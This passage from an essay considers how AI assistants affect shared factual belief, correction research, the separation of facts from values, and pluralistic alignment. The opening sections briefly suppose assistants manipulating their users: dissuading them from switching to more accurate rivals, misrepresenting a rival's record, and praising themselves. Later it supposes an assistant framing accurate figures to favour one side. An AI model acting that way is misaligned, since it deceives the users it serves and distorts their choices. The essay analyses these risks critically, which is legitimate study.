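This could slow the spread of a better source. As a rough calculation, if 10% of the remaining users switched to the accurate assistant each year after seeing its record, about 65% would have switched within ten years, because $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. If their own assistants dissuaded nine in ten of those people each year, only 1% of the remaining users would switch annually, and about 10% would have switched within ten years.

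Forethought describes a milder version, in which an early, mediocre tool wins people's trust and keeps it by praising itself and disparaging its rivals. In another essay, Forethought adds that maintaining distorted beliefs used to take constant human work, and that automation could allow it to be done with little effort. Societies also develop defences against new kinds of deception, but only as fast as people can adapt.

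Nobody has observed lock-in of this kind, and current evidence points the other way, since leading assistants mostly agree on basic facts and often contradict partisan users. Experience also corrects some false beliefs, though it corrects practical ones, such as beliefs about plumbing, more than beliefs about history. The scenario depends most on what people mean by an aligned assistant. An assistant trained only to satisfy its user could misrepresent a rival's record or leave it out, whereas one trained to be honest even when its user would prefer otherwise could only leave it out.

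Honesty has its own danger if most people use the same model. A model that tells a billion people the same false thing gets a perfect score on MASK, provided it gives the same answer without pressure. The mistake may also be harder to notice than a lie, because a sincerely wrong model is consistent, while one that lies under pressure contradicts itself in different conversations, which gives users and auditors a clue. People will also believe the mistake more readily the more honest the model has been on other subjects.

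Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that current alignment methods contribute to the problem. Rewarding answers that raters find safe and helpful narrows the range of ideas a model expresses. When many people write and think with similar models, they may come to agree because the models share defaults rather than because the people share evidence. Developers could train for more varied answers, but some of those answers would be wrong, and people asking about a drug dose do not want varied answers. It would make more sense to vary the explanations and lines of enquiry a model offers on open questions.

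### Governing AI without agreed evidence

AI safety also depends on shared factual knowledge. Governments need some agreement about evidence to decide which AI systems are too dangerous to release. If one party's voters believe that a model helped to plan an attack and the other's believe that the story was invented, a legislature will struggle to respond sensibly, whether or not the story is true. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue more generally that training a model to be safe works only if functioning institutions decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it, and that AI may weaken those institutions by eroding public consensus.

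Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) takes the argument furthest. Hardly anyone in power wants AI systems to take control from humans, so the essay attributes most of that risk to "unforced errors" by people who underestimate it. Its author would more than halve the estimated probability of a takeover if people were going to be well calibrated about the danger. This is one person's judgement, and it assumes that well-informed people would agree that the danger is serious. It also relies heavily on people avoiding a risk once they understand it, but competition between companies or countries could lead them to take it anyway. Still, officials who misjudge what a system can do will probably regulate it badly, whether the danger is larger or smaller than they think.

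### Institutions and competition

A critic could accept everything above and conclude that alignment researchers are the wrong people to solve the problem. No university expects each professor to be free of error. It relies on colleagues who disagree, journals that publish corrections and employers who punish fraud. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, make a similar argument in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, and want comparable machinery around AI:

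- AI agents would carry verifiable credentials that identify their owner and model version, and signed records would show who made a piece of content and with what tools.
- On request, an agent would set out its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would prove its conclusion wrong.
- Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-checked material that people and models could use as a reference.
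- The public would help to decide how many errors are acceptable before an AI system may work unsupervised in fields such as medicine and law.

Marchal and colleagues discuss several difficulties themselves. Records of who made each piece of content could help a government watch its critics. A long explanation can give users misplaced confidence, and the reasoning a model displays may not be what produced its answer. Knowing whether AI made a picture doesn't settle whether the picture misleads, since a real photograph can mislead when people take it out of context. Most of these proposals are untested at the scale that would matter.

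Competition would help most if rival models made different mistakes and customers could tell which made fewer. Customers mostly can't tell, so outside testers would have to inform them. Forethought proposes that independent evaluators publish how often each assistant's statements are true, debatable or false, and whether it contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. Evaluators could also test whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with the assistant. That would measure what people believe after using the assistant, which none of the developers' tests described above does. Outside testing would be much cheaper than building a rival assistant, so a charity or a university could afford it.

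Laws are riskier. Forethought sees a case for banning companies from letting an assistant systematically tell different audiences contradictory things, or from taking payment to make it favour someone. A ban on blatant falsehoods could also help if courts applied it narrowly, but a government could use it to enforce its own version of the facts.

Corrections may be the simplest place to start. A newspaper can print a correction where readers of the original story may see it, but when a developer fixes a false answer in a model, the people who received that answer aren't told. Marchal and colleagues suggest a public log of significant model updates and retractions. An assistant with memory could also notify the people who had asked.

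## Why agreement on facts leaves disagreement about values

Even if assistants corrected every false belief and everyone accepted the corrections, people would still vote against each other. David Hume gave the basic reason in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he complained that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Knowing that a speed limit saves lives isn't enough to decide whether to keep it. People also have to judge how much those lives matter compared with the limit's drawbacks.

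The twentieth-century American philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. In a wage dispute, one of his examples, a union and a company may disagree in belief, for instance about how far the cost of living has risen or what the company can afford. They also disagree in attitude, because the union wants higher wages and the company doesn't. Better information can end the disagreement in belief. It ends the disagreement in attitude only if the attitude depended on the belief, and Stevenson thought nobody could guarantee that in advance.

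### A speed limit and two voters

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes a similar division. It describes a person by the probability $p(s)$ they give to each possible state of the world $s$, and by the utility $u(a,s)$ they attach to the result of doing $a$ in that state. They choose the action with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Two people can agree on every $p$ and still differ on $u$.

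Suppose a proposed speed limit would save 20 lives and add 3 million hours of driving time each year, and Ana and Ben both accept these figures. Ana thinks saving a life is worth 200,000 hours (about 23 years) of other people's time. She would therefore accept up to 4 million hours of extra driving to save 20 lives, so she supports the limit. Ben thinks it is worth 100,000 hours, so he would accept only 2 million and opposes the limit. The limit is worthwhile if saving a life is worth more than 150,000 hours, and they can't determine that from more traffic data.

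The facts still restrict how far Ana and Ben can disagree. When the limit takes 3 million hours of people's time, Ana supports it if it saves more than 15 lives, and Ben supports it if it saves more than 30. If engineers found that it saved 40, both would support it, and if they found that it saved 10, both would oppose it. Their different values lead them to disagree only when the number is between 15 and 30.

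Correcting their beliefs may therefore bring their votes no closer together. Here is what could happen if one or both of them start with a wrong estimate and then learn that the true number is 20:

| Ana's first estimate | Ben's first estimate | Before the correction | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lives | 40 lives | Both support the limit | Ana supports it, Ben opposes it |
| 10 lives | 20 lives | Both oppose it | Ana supports it, Ben opposes it |
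| 10 lives | 40 lives | Ben supports it, Ana opposes it | Ana supports it, Ben opposes it |

In the last row, each ends up defending the other's old position.

Governments make this trade-off too, usually without saying so. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone studied 21 US states that had raised their speed limits and estimated that drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. Ana would have opposed those changes and Ben would have supported them. But the estimate had a sampling error of perhaps a third, and if the true figure was 90,000 hours, Ben should have opposed the changes as well, so part of the dispute is still about facts.

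### When shared facts end an agreement

The first two rows of the table show an agreement that lasted only as long as somebody was mistaken. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a more dramatic example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If a duellist's chance of winning is $p$, the duel is worth

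$$p - 5\,(1-p) = 6p - 5$$

to him, which is positive only if $p$ is above five sixths, or about 83%. Both want to fight, so each must think he is at least that likely to win. Say each puts his chances at 85%. They can't both be right, because their true chances add up to 100%.

Once the two duelists share one estimate of their chances, at most one of them still wants to fight. If they are evenly matched, neither does. If one has a 90% chance of winning, he still wants the duel but his opponent no longer does. In that case, sharing the estimate has turned their agreement to fight into a conflict over whether to fight, though the weaker man is much better off for knowing his odds.

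Political coalitions can rest on the same sort of mistake. A farmer might support a trade deal because she thinks it will raise food prices, while a shopper supports it because he thinks it will lower them. If an assistant told both of them the likely effect, their alliance would break up. A politician trying to pass the deal would see this as AI causing division.

The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". Gilboa and colleagues argue that a society shouldn't treat it as a reason to act. They ask society to follow its members only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. If everyone is then indifferent between two options, society should be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society combines beliefs and values separately, so that its probabilities are a weighted combination of individuals' probabilities and its utilities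 are a weighted combination of their utilities.

Averaging people's factual estimates and their values separately can produce a policy that none of them wants. Suppose Ana thinks a speed limit would save 13 lives and values each at 200,000 hours, while Ben thinks it would save 29 and values each at 100,000. Ana then values the benefit at 2.6 million hours and Ben at 2.9 million, and both think that is too little to justify the limit. A government that gave them equal weight would use the averages, 21 lives and 150,000 hours per life. It would value the benefit at 3.15 million hours and impose the limit. This is less undemocratic than it sounds, because each opposes the limit for a reason the other rejects.

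If engineers know how many lives the limit saves, the government should use that number rather than an average of two guesses, but there is no such number to look up for the worth of a life. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person's values should get. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) write in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that "tastes cannot be wrong", whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that somebody is mistaken. Many moral philosophers would reply that a taste for cruelty is wrong, but they can't show this the way an engineer can show that Ben's estimate is too high.

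### What corrections do to opinions

Experiments have repeatedly found that people accept a correction but keep the opinion it seems to bear on. In September 2016, for *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed Americans a news article about Donald Trump's claims that crime was rising. Some versions added official statistics showing a long-term fall. Participants then rated how crime had changed over the past ten years on a five-point scale, where 5 meant the largest increase. In one of the two samples, Trump supporters' average rating was 4.17 without the statistics and 3.31 with them. It was about 3.6 when the article included the statistics but also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting them. Trump's supporters thought the fact-checked article was less accurate and less fair than the one without the statistics, but they still moved towards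 its figures. Their opinion of Trump did not change significantly.

If voters still back a candidate after learning that a statistic in the candidate's favor was wrong, we learn little about their values. A voter may have a dozen reasons to back a candidate, and losing one of them shouldn't matter much.

Opinions about policy are a better test, since a policy often depends on fewer facts. Americans greatly overestimate the number of immigrants. In one survey they put it at 28% of the population when the true figure was 12%. In seven experiments over 11 years, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin told some participants the true figure (*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, 2019). Sides reports on the political science site Good Authority that in one experiment estimates fell by 6 points among people who only read the number, and by 11 among those whose own guess the researchers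 explicitly corrected. Views on whether to admit more or fewer immigrants did not consistently change. The researchers suspect that people may dislike immigration for other reasons and then guess a number that fits, which is the reverse of the usual explanation that high estimates cause the dislike.

Research on inequality has given similar results. The OECD working paper *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution* pooled 84 information treatments from 36 studies. Learning about inequality had a sizeable effect on people's perceptions and concerns but a rather small one on their demand for redistribution. A possible reason is that people hold policy opinions more firmly than beliefs about statistics. Lergetporer, Pache and Zeidler (2026) did not set out to test this explanation in *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?*, but their experiment fits it fairly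 well. They told some of more than 3,000 respondents how often such information fails to change people's views on redistribution. Those respondents became much more doubtful that information campaigns work, but supported them just as much as before.

Another explanation, mentioned in *Value in equality* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025), is that people may want less inequality but not trust their government to reduce it. Their support for a policy then also depends on a factual belief about the government, and correcting the statistic doesn't change that belief.

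*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested the effect of telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Among 10,527 participants, misperceptions of the consensus fell by 0.47 standard deviations. People's own belief in climate change rose by 0.1 or less, worry rose by about 0.05, and support for public action did not directly increase. The effect shrank at each step from learning about the consensus to supporting action. The participants were online volunteers, two-thirds of them with degrees, and people with larger misperceptions responded more, so the changes might be bigger in a typical population.

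Facts about other people's opinions may do little to change people's values either. University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people's support for action* describes a study in which people learned how many others support climate action. They still remembered this two weeks later, but their own policy preferences stayed the same, though they temporarily found climate policies more feasible. This result is mildly reassuring about fake accounts that invent a majority, at least where people have already made up their minds.

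People can also accept a fact and disagree about what it means. In *Same facts, different interpretations*, Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007) surveyed the same Americans repeatedly during the Iraq war. Most held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about events, but Democrats and Republicans interpreted them differently, and their opinions followed their interpretations. Better-informed people were more skilled at finding interpretations that supported their side. This suggests that knowledge alone may not bring the parties together, though the study did not experimentally vary what people knew. Nyhan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their crime experiment and did not find it. Trump's supporters who accepted that crime had fallen were no more inclined to credit tougher policing.

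Some interpretations are factual beliefs. Two people who know how many soldiers have died may disagree about whether the deaths will bring peace sooner, and events may eventually prove one of them right. Events won't settle a disagreement about whether peace is worth that many deaths.

Facts do sometimes change opinions. Gilens, in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or the share of the budget spent on foreign aid, significantly influenced Americans' political judgements. Good Authority mentions an experiment in which a broader set of facts about immigrants, including their economic success and how well they learn the language, increased support for immigration. *Immigration Is Difficult* found that explaining how hard it is to immigrate legally was more promising than correcting people's numbers. That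 makes sense if many people think immigrants should come legally, since this opinion assumes that most of them could. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) lists further studies in which facts and arguments changed policy attitudes or support for candidates. Persuasive chatbots have also shifted policy opinions by several points in a single conversation.

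My best reading of all this would be that a correction changes an opinion when the opinion actually depended on the fact.

It is partly hindsight, since nobody can reliably predict which facts an opinion depends on. An opinion may also depend on facts even if one correction doesn't change it. In the speed-limit example, Ben still opposes the limit when he learns that it saves 20 lives rather than 10, but he would have changed his mind if it saved 31.

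### Would informed people come to share values?

Many political disputes may be mainly factual. Gilboa and colleagues themselves think much disagreement comes from beliefs, because everyone wants peace and prosperity but people differ over how to get them. What people call their values can also depend on facts. For example, a man who says criminals deserve long sentences may mean that long sentences keep his street safe. One could check by asking whether he would still want long sentences if they made no difference to crime. Ozzie Gooen, who works on tools for forecasting and reasoning, thinks beliefs shape values more than values shape beliefs.

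Some philosophers expect that people who knew all the facts and reasoned well would end up with similar values. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that to call an act right is to say that all fully rational people would want it done in the circumstances. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), also expected people's moral beliefs to converge if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

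Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, then those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. The theorem has no counterpart for utilities. Ana can tell Ben exactly what she thinks a life is worth, and he can understand her perfectly without having any reason to change his own valuation.

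History offers some support for convergence. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, and those who once did relied heavily on false claims about enslaved people. But abolition took laws and wars too, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from better information. The philosophers' prediction is also nearly impossible to test, because it concerns people under ideal conditions. If two well-informed people still disagree, a believer in convergence can always say that one of them has missed something.

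In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues reject convergence as a basis for AI alignment. They think much alignment research relies on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would settle on a single ethics. They consider this assumption doubtful and unnecessary. People of different religions share cities without settling which religion is true, because they have conventions, laws and courts that keep their disagreements manageable. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to fit into such arrangements by following the norms of their setting, letting communities adapt them, changing as norms change, and answering to many overlapping authorities instead of one.

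This seems more likely to work than waiting for everyone to agree, but people within a community also disagree. A teenager in a strict religious town, for example, may want an assistant that doesn't follow the town's norms. Some decisions, such as a road's speed limit, also have to be the same for every community.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes one such decision. The United States needed a single algorithm to decide which patients get donated kidneys, and the weight it gave to age or medical history could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. The groups took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. Even with better data on how many years of life each rule would save, they would still have had to decide whether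 a 30-year-old should go ahead of a 60-year-old who had waited longer.

The essay argues that democracy depends on lasting groups, such as parties and movements, that expect to keep dealing with each other and accept defeat because they may win next time. If that is right, the kidney rule was acceptable partly because the people affected had fought over it themselves, and a faster way to calculate a compromise could leave that out.

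### Pluralistic alignment

Alignment researchers have tried to build some of this disagreement into the models. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out the main options in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Applied to the speed limit, they look like this:

- Overton pluralism. The model presents the range of reasonable answers. It might explain that the limit is worth having for someone who values a life at more than 150,000 hours, and why people disagree about that.
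- Steerable pluralism. The model answers from a particular outlook when someone asks it to, so Ana and Ben could each get advice based on their own values.
- Distributional pluralism. The model's answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. If 60% of the public supports the limit, the model supports it in 60% of its answers.

Each option works badly if it is applied to facts as well as values. If 20% of a population thinks that vaccines cause autism, a model that matched the population would give that answer one time in five. A steerable model that gave Ana and Ben different numbers of lives saved would do what pessimists about personalisation fear. So pluralistic alignment needs a line between what may vary and what may not, and people disagree about where to draw it. "Overton" refers to the range of views that a society treats as acceptable, so somebody has to decide where that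 range ends.

An assistant that adapted to each user's values but gave everyone the same facts would still be better than one that flattered them. It would tell Ben that the limit saves 20 lives, even if he had hoped for fewer, and then help him argue that 20 lives don't justify the delay. Ana would get the same number, so the two could at least argue about whether saving 20 lives is worth the delay.

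Other researchers use models to combine people's views, and *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews their projects. In one, Generative Social Choice, GPT-4 read participants' opinions and wrote statements that it predicted would win more support than the ones people had proposed. 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". The method produces a set of statements for different groups, so it can describe a disagreement accurately without ending it. Other projects train a model to predict how a person would vote on questions they haven't seen, so that the model could stand in for them.

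Lazar and Manuali think language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They argue that voting and deliberating are valuable partly because people do these things themselves, so even a perfect prediction of everyone's vote could not replace the vote. People with conflicting interests and deep moral disagreements also need a procedure that the losing side can see was fair. Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about informal politics, where models could help people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

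### Why accuracy gives no authority over values

Suppose an assistant predicts road deaths better than any engineer. Ana and Ben should both accept its estimate of 20 lives, but its record on road deaths gives them no reason to accept its opinion of what a life is worth. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know best what an operation would do to a patient, but the patient still decides whether to have it.

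If moral facts exist, a very capable model might know them too. But developers test factual reliability against known answers, and they have no agreed list of correct values to test against. It could be very hard to tell a model that reasoned superbly about ethics from one that only sounded as if it did. Even if a model were right, people might reasonably refuse to let it overrule them.

An assistant can promote its values without stating them. Spread across 20 million drivers, the 3 million hours come to nine minutes each a year. "It saves 20 lives for nine minutes of your time" and "it wastes 3 million hours a year" are both accurate, but they encourage opposite conclusions. An assistant that always chose the first wording would favor Ana's side. Because a few companies supply most assistants, the same wording could reach most voters in a country.

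A reliable assistant could still help Ana and Ben a lot without taking sides. It could tell them that their dispute depends on whether a life is worth 150,000 hours, which neither may have realised. It could point out that Ben supports hospital spending that values a life at far more than 100,000 hours, and ask whether he means to treat roads differently. It could also look for a better policy. Suppose a limit on only the most dangerous roads would save 12 of the 20 lives and add 1 million hours of travel. Ben would support it, because he thinks 12 lives are worth 1.2 million hours. Ana would prefer it to the full limit, because saving the other 8 lives would add 250,000 hours per life, which is more than even she thinks a life is worth. They could both vote for this limit while still disagreeing about the value of a life.
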